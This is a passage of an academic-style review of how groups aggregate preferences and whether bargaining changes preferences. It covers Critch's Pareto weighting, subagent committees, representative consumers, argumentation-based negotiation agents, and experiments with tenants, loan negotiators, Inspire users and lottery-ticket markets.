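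Critch proved that any Pareto-efficient plan must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that this person gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1 = 9 : 1

Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the robot divided a second cake that also looked red, and Alice and Bob had both considered the two colours independent, the weights would reach 81 to 1. When members share beliefs, their probabilities are equal, so the weights do not change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

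The robot favours Alice when it sees red and Bob when it sees green, though neither of them wants that pattern for its own sake. It is settling a bet between them. Its instructions for both colours were complete before it saw any cake, so its ranking of whole plans never changed. Someone who watched it divide red cakes for a week might still conclude that it was growing fond of Alice. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

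The result depends on Alice and Bob knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing. If Alice thought Bob had seen the cake, she would revise her estimate instead of betting.

It is also debatable whether a group should honour such an agreement. Alice and Bob both want the bet only because their beliefs conflict. Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that a group has no duty to respect it. The group could instead form its own single set of beliefs. But Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that such a group generally cannot honour every unanimous preference unless one member becomes a kind of dictator. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this with a narrower unanimity condition that covers only gambles whose odds everyone accepts. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs.

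With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group would put the chance of red at 50 per cent. The bet would then be worth 15 to each of them, or 30 in total, while an even split is worth 40. The group therefore prefers the split, even though both members prefer the bet. The group and its members disagree only about the odds, although the group's ranking looks like a collective taste for equality that neither member has. If Alice and Bob held the group's beliefs, they would want to split the cake too.

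### Groups in which everyone has a veto

Many negotiations require unanimous consent. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that switches pizzas only if all its members agree. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has.

The committee keeps whichever pizza it has, even when offered a small payment to swap, so it is not indifferent between the two. No utility function over pizzas fits this behaviour, but a dealer can't drain the committee's money as one could with the flatmates. A stranger might think the committee is sentimentally attached to its current pizza, though neither member is.

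Wentworth concluded that a group could stay like this without losing anything, but later withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that the members can gain by signing a contract. In its example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

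John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes they keep what they have, so John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so John expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and David (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. If one kind of offer is more common, they can lift a veto at random, with odds that leave the chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged.

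Once both vetoes are gone, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This is neither man's ranking, because John still ranks mushroom above anchovy and David still ranks anchovy above pepperoni. The pair didn't have this ranking before they negotiated either, since they had no stable preference between anchovy and pepperoni or between anchovy and mushroom. In this case, negotiation creates a group preference without changing what either member likes.

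The argument assumes that both men expect the same offers and keep their word. If David expects far more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no odds that suit them both, although they could then add a bet to the contract. They may also fail to agree on how to share the gain.

### Treating a market as one consumer

Economists often describe a population's purchases as if one "representative consumer" had made them. Sometimes the description is exact. Suppose a tea drinker and a coffee drinker have equal incomes, and each spends everything on their own drink. Together they buy what one person with their combined income would buy by always spending half on tea and half on coffee. This imaginary person would rather have one tin of each than two tins of either, while the tea drinker would rather have two tins of tea and the coffee drinker two tins of coffee.

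Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, give a general method for cases like this, in which people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. To describe the group's preferences, they take the logarithm of the smallest sum that buys each person a given level of satisfaction, then average these logarithms, weighting by income. As in Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted average across the members produces a group ranking that none of them may hold.

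Outside special cases, a group's total demand need not resemble any member's. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from individual excess demand to the total: it does not jump when prices change slightly, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Any pattern with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of ordinary consumers, at least while no price is too close to zero.

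A population can therefore buy one bundle of goods when it could have afforded a second, and later buy the second when it could have afforded the first. A single textbook consumer with fixed preferences never does this, but a population can, partly because price changes shift wealth between people. If wheat becomes more expensive, wheat farmers get richer, and total spending moves towards whatever they like. Wentworth treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden variable, since two markets with the same people and prices may make different choices if their histories left different people rich. Kirman and a co-author found that the three properties are still the only ones guaranteed even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

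Kirman points out that a representative consumer can match every total purchase and still prefer one situation to another when all the real consumers prefer the reverse. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives an example with two goods and two consumers on equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, each consumer needs 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but the representative needs only about 12 per cent more. If each consumer's income rises from $100 to $140 when the price doubles, both are worse off, because each needed $175. The representative needed only about $112, so it prefers the new situation.

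The gap comes from the way an economist infers the representative's preferences from total purchases. The price rises in small steps, and the compensation for each step is the price increase times the quantity bought. Jerison gave the two consumers tastes that make them buy much less of the good as soon as they fall slightly below their original standard of living. Partway through the price rise, the average compensation is too small to keep one of them at that standard. That person buys much less, total purchases fall, and the compensation for the next step is even smaller.

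Jerison also found limits to the mismatch. If the representative buys bundle A instead of a cheaper bundle B, at least one real consumer prefers their share of A to their share of B, because at least one person's share of B costs less than that person spent, so they could have bought it and chose not to. The complete reversal therefore arises only for preferences that an economist infers from a chain of purchases. In examples based on common macroeconomic models, the mismatch in required income was no more than about 3.4 per cent. The 75 per cent case also needs unusual tastes, with both consumers buying less of one of the goods as they become richer.

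### Whether the group itself prefers anything

In many of these cases, an observer can find a group preference in the sense of a ranking shown by the group's joint choices. Finding such a ranking does not settle whether the group is an agent that prefers one thing to another.

List and Pettit give the best reason to think that some groups are agents in their own right. They describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, even if each member's views are consistent, but the party must answer to voters for all three decisions together. If it wants to pursue any purpose over time, it will sometimes have to overrule its current majority to stay consistent with its earlier decisions. Anyone predicting what such a party will do in September therefore needs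 to know its earlier commitments as well as its members' wishes.

On the opposing view, talk of group preferences is only a short way of describing the members, their resources and the rules that combine their choices. Kirman's work supports this for markets. A representative consumer fitted to today's purchases may stop matching the population after a change in policy, because the policy moves income from some people to others. If the tea drinker's income doubles, the representative consumer for the tea drinker and the coffee drinker now spends two-thirds of the total on tea. Nothing in the pair resists the change or acts to reverse it, and it would be odd to say the pair has come to like tea more.

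The bookkeeping view is right about markets and about the flatmates, who have no ranking to explain. It fits John and David less well once they have signed. Their contract keeps them moving from anchovy to pepperoni on evenings when David, choosing alone, would still pick anchovy, and it would do the same if the pizzeria's prices or the order of offers changed. If preferring something means reliably choosing it, the pair prefers pepperoni to anchovy. By the same standard, a company prefers the safety guard if it always votes on reasons and acts on the conclusion. These preferences are modest because the members could abolish them by tearing up the contract or changing the voting rule.

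A group's choices are therefore poor evidence of what its members prefer, which is why economists who study household spending test whether a couple behaves like one consumer instead of assuming it. The same caution applies if a group of language models shows a bias that its members lack when tested alone. Changing the voting rule while keeping the same members is a useful check. The workers' company switches from accepting the pay sacrifice to rejecting it when the workers vote on the conclusion instead of the reasons, although none of them has changed their mind.

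The check is less clear when members talk before they vote. List and Pettit note that discussion may bring people's views closer together. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting is then consistent and matches the views of the person in the middle, so the group holds no opinion that all of its members lack. But some members may have had to change their minds to reach that point.

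## Software agents that argue, and what arguments can change

Discussion can change the minds of two bargainers as well as those of a voting group. The models of Nash and Rubinstein leave this out because their bargainers exchange only offers. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to design agents that also exchange reasons, an approach called argumentation-based negotiation. In their review of the field, *Argumentation-based negotiation*, Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004) objected to three assumptions in older designs: that an agent can compare any two deals before the talks begin, that its ranking reflects its real interests, and that the ranking never changes. In most of the models that followed, arguments change an agent's beliefs but not its basic wants, even though these objections resemble the view that negotiation creates preferences.

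### Offers and reasons

In *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, Amgoud and Vesic (2011) imagine two professors hiring a research assistant. The first ranks the candidates Carla, John, Mary, and the second ranks them John, Carla, Mary. If the professors can only name candidates, either one of them gives way, they settle on Mary, or they hire nobody. If they can also give reasons, the first professor can mention that Carla has the better publication record and has recently worked on the second professor's topic. The second professor didn't know this, and now prefers Carla too.

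A reason can also help without changing anyone's ranking. In an example from the 2004 review, a union rejects an offer and management responds with a different pension plan. The union had objected because the offer did not reduce working hours. If it had explained this, management would not have wasted time on pensions.

Researchers in this field also count threats and promises as arguments. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, describe two robots on Mars. One asks the other to dig for a mineral, and the second robot refuses. The first can then threaten to break the second robot's antenna, or promise to help move the second robot's equipment the next day. If the second robot starts digging, the digging has only derived value for it, like the light switch in Turrini's example, because it wants a working antenna and still has no interest in the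 mineral.

### A car buyer who changes his mind

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, set out precisely what a reason does. In their model each agent has a set of desires, and each desire has a fixed worth. The agent also has beliefs about what state of the world a contract would bring about. The contract's perceived utility is

total worth of the desires the agent expects it to satisfy − cost of the agent's part in it

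The contract's actual utility is calculated with the same formula, using the results it would really have. Agents know the exact value of their desires and the cost of their own actions, so they can be wrong only about results.

A contract is acceptable to an agent if the agent expects to do at least as well under it as it could by acting alone. Two agents can reach a deal only if some contract is acceptable to both. If no such contract exists, more offers will not help, but an argument might make a contract acceptable to an agent that had ruled it out.

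In the paper's main example, a buyer wants a safe car, which is worth 18 to him, and cheap spare parts, which are worth 12. A Volvo and a Toyota each cost $10,000, which counts as 10. The buyer thinks only the Volvo is safe and only the Toyota has cheap parts, so the Volvo scores 18 − 10 = 8 and the Toyota 12 − 10 = 2. The seller then tells him that Toyotas do as well as Volvos in the major safety tests, which raises the Toyota's score to 18 + 12 − 10 = 20.

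The conversation continues in two sequels. The buyer asks about a Honda, which he could not rank because he knew nothing about its safety, and learns that it is safe, has cheap parts and costs $8,000. The seller, who wants to clear old Toyota stock, then mentions a new $3,000 tax cut for locally made cars. The buyer knows that the Toyota is local and the Honda imported, so he infers that the tax cut applies only to the Toyota.

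| What the buyer has just learned | Volvo | Toyota | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 2 | Unknown |
| The Toyota is safe | 8 | 20 | Unknown |
| The Honda is safe, with cheap parts, for $8,000 | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Locally made cars earn a $3,000 tax cut | 8 | 23 | 22 |

The buyer's favourite car changes from the Volvo to the Toyota, then to the Honda, and then back to the Toyota. Throughout, he values safety at 18 and cheap parts at 12. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney describe these shifts as a change in his preferences over contracts, and his ranking of the cars does change. But new information explains every shift, so his preferences don't change in the stricter sense.

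A real preference change could produce the same switch from Volvo to Toyota. If the seller had instead persuaded the buyer to lower the value he placed on safety to 5, while he still believed that only the Volvo was safe, the Volvo would score 5 − 10 = −5 and the Toyota 2.

Another choice would distinguish this buyer from the one who heard about the safety tests. Each is offered two other cars at $10,000, one he knows is safe but expensive to repair and one he knows is unsafe but cheap to repair. The buyer who learned about the tests still picks the safe car, by 8 to 2, while the buyer who cares less about safety picks the unsafe one, by 2 to −5. An experimenter looking for changed preferences should therefore offer options whose features the agent already knows, so that its beliefs about them cannot explain the result.

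The seller may also be lying. If the Toyota is in fact unsafe, the buyer trades a car worth 8 for one worth 2, while expecting 20. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney show that arguing can leave agents better or worse off. Amgoud and Vesic seem to disagree, concluding that arguing can improve an outcome but never worsen it. However, they compare the best outcomes that talks with and without arguments could reach, and they define the ideal outcome as what both agents would accept after hearing all of each other's arguments, whether or not those arguments are true. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney's result is therefore the better guide for someone dealing with a car seller.

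### Whether arguments can reach the desires themselves

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney left changes in desires for later work. They sketch a seller who persuades a customer to start caring about safety, then shows him that the car he likes is unsafe. With the numbers above, a customer who cares only about cheap parts scores the Toyota at 2 and the Volvo at −10. Once safety is worth 18 to him, the Volvo scores 8 and he prefers it, although he has learned nothing new about either car.

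Whether this customer has a new basic desire depends on how the seller persuaded him. If he had always wanted to stay alive and the seller showed him accident figures, the value he places on safety derives from that desire, and he has only learned how much safety matters. If he came to want safety for its own sake, his preferences have changed. The two cases look the same in a model that lists safety as a basic desire.

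Many of the goals in this literature are derived. In another example from the 2004 review, a researcher wants to go to Sydney to present a paper at a conference. Someone can attack this goal by showing that the travel plan will not work, or by pointing out a similar conference in Perth. The researcher may then give up the trip to Sydney but still wants to present the paper. *A Constrained Argumentation System for Practical Reasoning* defines a desire as justified only if it holds in the current state of the world, so a change in belief can make a desire justified or unjustified.

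The same is true of an early forerunner, PERSUADER, a program that advised on labour disputes. Sycara-Cyranski (1985), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses*, explains that one of its aims was to change how much importance a party attaches to an issue. It did so with a tree of the party's goals, which for a company had profits at the top. In one example, a textile company refuses to let seniority decide promotions and layoffs. The mediator argues that seniority improves morale, which makes the plant more efficient and production cheaper. If this argument succeeds, the company cares more about seniority because it cares as much as ever about profits. (The company actually replies that many of its key employees are junior. It then agrees to seniority with an exception for some workers, in return for extra seniority for union officers.)

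Amgoud and Vesic go further and let agents revise their goals. In their model, an argument for an offer combines beliefs with a goal that the offer would serve. An agent that receives a new argument of this kind may come to believe that the offer serves a goal it already has, or it may adopt a new goal.

But in the model, the way each agent ranks arguments by strength never changes. This ranking covers every argument that the agents' shared language can express, including those that nobody has yet put forward. The weight an agent will give a newly adopted goal is therefore fixed before the talks start, and anyone who could read the ranking could predict the agent's response. *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation* (Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2007) makes the same assumption. Language models, which persuade each other in ordinary prose, have no such ranking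 for a researcher to read.

Amgoud and Vesic also prove that if agents exchange only offers, the agents' rankings of those offers do not change. This follows from how Amgoud and Vesic define an agent, since only arguments can alter anything in it, so the proof is not evidence about whether haggling can change the preferences of people or other programs.

They suggest that a model would have to treat preferences as conclusions that agents can argue about to let the strength ranking change too. *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* (2006) comes closer to this, with separate systems for arguing about beliefs, which desires to adopt, and plans. Such an agent could leave a negotiation with a desire it did not have at the start. That desire would still depend partly on the designer, who chose how the agent compares arguments.

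### Agents with both utilities and arguments

Fossey, Mailly and Moraitis (2025), in *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation*, combine the two approaches. Their agents use utilities to choose offers and arguments to check them. In a car sale, for instance, an agent scores the colour, price and delivery date, and adds up the weighted scores. It starts by demanding the best possible deal and gradually lowers its target:

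target = 1 − (1 − *m*) × *t*^(1/*e*)

Here *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, *m* is the final target, and *e* controls how early the agent concedes. If *m* is 0.4 and *e* is 1, the target halfway through is 0.7. The agent is following a schedule it had from the beginning, even though it seems to become easier to please.

Even when an offer meets the target, the agent accepts it only if the arguments for it are consistent with the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the agent explains its objection, and the other side can use this explanation to choose its next offer.

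The team ran 100 negotiations over two issues and 100 over three. With two issues, agents that did not argue reached a deal in 94 per cent of negotiations, compared with 67 per cent for agents that argued. With three issues, the figures were 100 and 64 per cent. But when the team counted only deals that fitted the agents' beliefs, the figures for agents that did not argue fell to 40 per cent with two issues and 29 per cent with three.

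Persuasion probably accounts for part of this advantage, because an argument can remove an objection to a deal. Part of it may come from screening, since the arguing agents check offers against their own beliefs before making them. The agents they were compared with were also a different program, which may explain some of the difference. During the talks, each agent revises its beliefs and its estimate of what the other side wants, but not its own utilities or weights.

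The system's "beliefs" can include ethical, social and legal principles, which makes some changes harder to classify. Suppose an agent refuses a car because the manufacturer mistreats its workers. The agent could change its mind on learning that the manufacturer has reformed, which would be new information about the car. It could also be persuaded that buyers bear no responsibility for a manufacturer's conduct. It would then rank buying the car above walking away without having learned anything new about the car. That fits the definition of a preference change, even though the utility function is the same as before. The published agreement rates do not separate the two kinds of argument.

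### Preference change as a rule in the program

Other modellers leave out the arguments and program the change in preferences directly. In *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023) simulate 300 agents choosing a point on a line from 0 to 1. Each agent has an ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point. Two randomly chosen agents bargain with the current outcome as their disagreement point, and their deal becomes the current outcome for the next pair. The deal reached after ten rounds is final.

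When outcomes lie on a line, the Nash solution is the median of the two agents' ideal points and the current outcome. If the ideals are 0.2 and 0.6 and the current outcome is 0.9, the agents agree on 0.6. In the standard version, their ideals then stay the same. In a variant called "Unselfish Nash", each agent moves its ideal towards the point halfway between the other's ideal and the current outcome. The first agent moves from 0.2 towards 0.75, and the second from 0.6 towards 0.55. Their preferences have changed, because they keep the new ideals and have learned nothing about the options.

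The agents' ideals changed because the modellers wrote a rule that changes them. The modellers could have written the opposite rule, which represents resentment by driving both agents' ideals apart after every deal, and the program would have run equally well. Dharan and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times. Such runs can show what would happen to a group if bargaining changed its members in this way, but not that bargaining does change them.

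In this case the effect on the group was small. The team measured the total distance from the agents' ideals to the final outcome and divided it by the smallest possible total, so a perfect result is 1. The average was 1.16 with fixed ideals and 1.17 with shifting ones. In a third version the ideals stayed fixed but the more selfish agent in each pair moved the deal toward its own ideal, and the average rose to 1.24. Unequal bargaining power had a larger effect than shifting ideals, partly because ten rounds involve at most 20 of the 300 agents and most ideals never move.

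## Evidence from human negotiators and from household spending

Dharan and colleagues wrote a rule that makes bargaining change their agents' preferences. Finding out whether bargaining changes people's preferences requires observation. Some researchers have asked negotiators what they would accept, or how much they like a proposal. Economists who study families test this less directly, by looking at what couples buy and working out whether two people with fixed preferences could have bought it.

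### A landlord that always offers an elevator

Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports an internet experiment from April 2005 in which 42 students at the University of Karlsruhe each negotiated a tenancy contract with a software landlord. They could bargain over the monthly rent, an elevator and a balcony. Everything else about the apartment was the same for everyone.

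A scripted program played the landlord. Every offer included an elevator for 13 students, and no offer did for 14. Every offer included a balcony for another seven students, and no offer did for eight. The program set the other terms at random, with a slight tendency to concede as the talks went on. If each side made six offers without reaching a deal, an arbitrator imposed a contract. A second landlord then offered a better contract, which gave students in all the groups the same final terms. Finally, the students stated how far the rent would have to fall to make up for losing the elevator and, separately, the balcony.

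| The landlord's offers | Students | Average rent cut for losing the elevator | Average rent cut for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an elevator | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never an elevator | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

If the students' preferences were fixed, the averages should differ only by chance. Gimpel found significant differences for the elevator (12.9 against 4.9) and the balcony (31.3 against 3.9), the two places where the scripts differed.

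Gimpel's explanation starts from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. A tenant who keeps seeing an elevator in the landlord's offers begins to feel entitled to it. The offer becomes a reference point from which the tenant measures gains and losses separately on each issue. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

This can prevent a deal. Suppose a tenant values each weekly hour of garden use at 1 point and each square metre of cellar at 1 point. The landlord offers 5 hours and 3 square metres, worth 8 points. The tenant asks for 6 and 4, worth 10, and the landlord replies with 3 and 8, worth 11. But if the first offer has become the reference point, and losses from it count double, the new offer is worth only 8 + 5 − (2 × 2) = 9, while the tenant's own request is still worth 10. The tenant then rejects an offer that, by their original values,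 is better than what they asked for.

The experiment tests this idea cleverly, but it is small. The two balcony groups differed by 13.3 in what they wanted for the elevator, although their scripts treated elevators alike. That accidental gap is larger than the gap of 8.0 between the two elevator groups, which Gimpel counts as support. (The significance test used ranks, so a few very high answers could pull an average up without affecting the test much.) The balcony figures fall in the expected order: students who always saw a balcony wanted 31.3, students who saw one in some offers wanted 10.7 or 14.1, and students who never saw one wanted 3.9. The elevator figures don't follow that order, because students who saw an elevator in only some offers wanted more for it than students who saw one in every offer.

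The answers also had no financial consequences for the students. One participant won €50 in a lottery unrelated to anyone's choices. Gimpel points out that nobody accepted the landlord's first offer, which would have been the quickest way into the lottery, so the students seem to have taken the bargaining seriously. This doesn't show whether they would have paid the amounts they stated.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be a preference change in the strict sense. A landlord that puts an elevator in every offer may suggest that elevators are standard in that part of the market, and a student could reasonably ask for more to give up something that other landlords include. The student would then have new information about the alternatives, though not about the apartment. The students may also have always disliked losing what someone had offered them, just as the bicycle buyer may always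 have minded broken promises. Nobody asked the students again a week later, and Gimpel allows that the original preferences may return. In that case, Gimpel suggests, negotiation software should wait a while before proposing improvements to a deal.

The endowment effect is itself disputed. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory*, report that the gap between what people demand for goods like mugs and what they would pay for them can appear or disappear depending on the experimental procedure. Gimpel's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because all four groups answered the same questions under the same procedure. But if owning something does not generally make people value it more, there is less reason to expect that imagining owning it would.

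### Liking one's own proposals

*Dynamic Valuation* (Neale, Ross and Curhan, 2002), a working paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2004, studied face-to-face negotiations. Participants played a student or a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals for the terms of a student loan. After making or accepting a proposal, they liked it more than they had before. Dissonance theory predicts this, since it holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done.

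A rival theory, reactance, predicts that people will also devalue whatever the other side proposes. The loan officers did this, but the students did not. Neale and colleagues also varied whether participants rated the proposals beforehand and whether they could chat briefly before the first offers. Both affected the shifts in liking, how often the pairs agreed, and how satisfied they were afterwards. So negotiation does not make everyone devalue an opponent's offer, and a few minutes of conversation can alter the effect.

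Negotiators' increased liking for their own proposals may be a statistical artifact, although it looks like good evidence of preference change because it concerns the same options they were negotiating over. According to *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, when ratings are imperfect and choices partly reflect what people really like, experiments that compare ratings before and after a choice will show chosen options rising and rejected ones falling even if nobody's attitude has changed.

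Suppose a hundred people each rate two loan proposals at 5 out of 10. Half of them actually like the first at 6 and the second at 4, and the other half the reverse, but the initial ratings were too rough to show it. Each person now puts forward the proposal they prefer. If the second ratings are accurate, each person's rating will rise from 5 to 6 for the proposal they made and fall from 5 to 4 for the other. Their choices revealed preferences that the initial ratings missed, and the negotiation didn't change those preferences.

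The trap could explain some or all of people's liking for their own proposals. It explains the loan officers' reaction less well, because the other side had picked those proposals. An officer might instead take a student's enthusiasm for a proposal as a sign that it favours students, which is a belief about the proposal rather than a new preference.

Such shifts also occur when people decide alone. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak had participants choose between two job offers and rate the features of the jobs before, during and after the decision. Participants came to rate the features of the job they eventually chose more highly and those of the other job lower. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe a long-standing debate about whether these changes follow a choice or help to bring it about. Either way, a study of negotiators needs a comparison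 group that decides alone. If people who choose a loan from a list come to like it as much as people who haggled for it, then deciding is responsible and haggling adds nothing.

### Why people turn down better deals

A much larger dataset comes from Inspire, a website for practising negotiation. *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes* (Vetschera, 2006) analyses a case in which a buyer and a supplier bargain for up to three weeks over bicycle parts. They must agree on the price, delivery time, payment terms and conditions for returns, which together allow 180 possible contracts.

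Before the talks begin, each user rates the importance of the four issues and scores every possible value of each. The system shows the user complete contracts with the scores they imply, and the user can correct those scores. The result is a utility function that adds the scores across issues. When the parties reach a deal, the system checks whether it is Pareto-efficient and, if not, proposes contracts that improve on it.

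Gimpel cites Cray and Kersten's study of Inspire, in which 60.2 per cent of the agreements were inefficient according to the preferences that users had stated at the start. Yet only 20.8 per cent of negotiators were willing to accept one of the proposed improvements. Gimpel also cites Vetschera's earlier analysis of thousands of Inspire negotiations, in which behaviour did not fit the stated utilities in about 25 per cent of cases.

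The 60.2 per cent is little evidence that preferences changed, because neither party knows the other's utility function, and two people with stable preferences can easily miss the best of 180 contracts. The refusals are harder to explain, because if the negotiators still wanted what they had said they wanted, the system was offering them a gain without asking them to give anything up. Gimpel suggests that their preferences had changed, so they no longer saw the offer as an improvement, but also lists other explanations.

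One possibility is that the stated utilities were wrong from the start. Vetschera's data provide a partial check, because many users gave scores that contradicted their role. Nearly a quarter of sellers gave scores for price that did not rise steadily with the price. If these sellers had merely filled in the form badly, they should still have bargained for high prices, but they tended to end up with lower ones. Vetschera concludes that these users had misunderstood the case but recorded their mistaken preferences correctly.

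So the scores carried some information, but they were imprecise. Vetschera studied 2,250 negotiations, of which 1,626 ended in a deal. In those deals, the measured features of both parties' utility functions account for 24 to 32 per cent of the variation in the agreed terms. A small error in the scores is also enough to explain a refusal. If the system scores a new contract 2 points higher for a buyer on a 100-point scale, but the buyer's scores are off by 5 points, the buyer may rightly judge it worse than the old one.

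The timing of users' revisions to their scores is another clue. About 23 per cent of users stated their utilities more than once. A user who has made a slip will probably correct it quickly, and about a third of the revisions came within ten minutes of the previous version. But 42 per cent came after a week or more, when the talks could have been well under way. Bargaining may have changed these users' preferences, or they may have come to understand the case better. Nobody knows how often users who were not negotiating would have revised their scores after the same interval.

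The effort involved may also lead parties to turn down an improvement. Inspire often proposes several, and the parties have to open a new negotiation to settle on one. After three weeks of negotiating over bicycle parts, some might prefer to be finished. Others may want to save face, because accepting an improvement means admitting that they could have done better. Neither motive requires a change in how people rank the contracts, but neither explains why a quarter of cases were already inconsistent with the stated utilities during the talks. Either a changed preference or imprecise scores combined with some fatigue could explain both the refusals and the inconsistencies.

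These explanations would not be hard to separate. The system could ask the parties for fresh scores as soon as they agree, before it shows them any improvement, and ask the same questions of people who had read the case but never negotiated. If the negotiators' scores moved towards the signed deal and the others' did not, effort and saving face during a renegotiation could not be the reason.

The Inspire participants also had little to base their preferences on. The case told them which direction was better for them on each issue but not how much each issue mattered. Even so, buyers gave more weight than sellers to delivery and returns, and sellers gave more weight to price and payment. People had evidently formed these preferences from a short description of their role. Preferences of this kind might well shift during three weeks of argument, but that would be weak evidence that a parent's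 preferences would shift while bargaining over custody.

### Do markets uncover preferences or make them?

Contrary to Gimpel, many economists think that experience helps people discover preferences they already have. Charles Plott set out this view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarises it as the claim that people have coherent preferences that their decisions do not always reveal. Many kinds of bias can affect their decisions in an unfamiliar task, but with practice and enough at stake, they find out what they wanted all along. On this view, a trader whose asking price falls over ten rounds has learned to act on a preference that hasn't changed.

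Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003) tested Plott's account against what they call the shaping hypothesis, that market prices act as cues and pull people's valuations towards them. The paper examined the well-known gap between what people demand to give something up and the smaller amount they would pay to get it. This gap tends to shrink when people trade repeatedly, as Plott's account would suggest. Their later paper, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), explains how shaping can produce the same result.

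Many of these experiments use second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. The announced price is therefore higher than most people's bids, and if bidders move towards it, their bids rise. When people sell in such an auction, the price is the second-lowest asking price, so moving towards it lowers most asking prices. This can bring bids and asking prices closer together even if nobody has discovered what the item is worth to them.

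Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler in which groups of ten traded coffee mugs. In second-price auctions, bids rose and asking prices fell. In ninth-price auctions, where the announced price is near the other end of the range, bids fell and asking prices rose. Honest bidding is the best strategy under both rules, so people who were discovering a fixed value for a mug should have arrived at the same value under both.

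Plott's hypothesis has a plausible mechanism, which economists call market discipline. Suppose a lottery ticket is really worth £4 to you, you ask £6 and the market price is £5. You have missed a profitable sale, and next time you will probably ask for less. But a lower ask moves you towards both your own value of £4 and the market price of £5, so it doesn't show whether you are discovering your preference or the market is shaping it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to find traders whose mistakes lose them no money.

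Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) did this with 204 participants in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*. In each round, everyone in a market owned a lottery ticket and stated the price they wanted for it. The middle asking price became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less sold at that price. The experimenters resolved the lotteries in the laboratory at the end, so nobody could resell a ticket outside, and others' opinions of a ticket gave no information about its prizes or odds.

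Some tickets paid £9 with a probability of 20 per cent and £2 otherwise, an average of £3.40. Their owners traded in markets with people who held better tickets, which kept the market price between £7 and £9. Most owners of the poor tickets sold them at a large profit in every round and had no mistakes to correct. Yet their median asking price rose from £4.40 to £6.45 over eight rounds. In ordinary markets, where everybody held the same poor ticket, it fell from £4.00 to £3.70.

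The team then moved the first group into ordinary markets. Their median asking price dropped to £5.40 before they had seen any new prices, as if they had partly known that £6.45 was too much. Market discipline now lowered prices further, but after eight more rounds the average was still £4.42, compared with £3.68 among people who had never seen the high prices.

In another part of the experiment, participants guessed the price in a neighbouring market from a list of ranges. Some saw a list with high ranges in the middle, and others saw one with low ranges there. The ticket was the same for everyone, but the difference in lists moved the median asking price in the first round to £10.05 in one group and £5.40 in the other. After eight rounds of trading, the median market prices still differed, at £5.70 and £4.20.

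Isoni and colleagues suggest that people have imprecise preferences. A trader may be sure that a lottery ticket is worth more than £3.50 and less than £5, but unable to narrow it down further. Market discipline will correct an asking price of £6.45, but once the price is within the range, trading gives the trader no reason to change it. These results count against the idea that people already have an exact value for a ticket and only need practice to find it. They count almost as much against the idea that people have no value and make one up on the spot, because in that case the asking prices would not have fallen back so readily.

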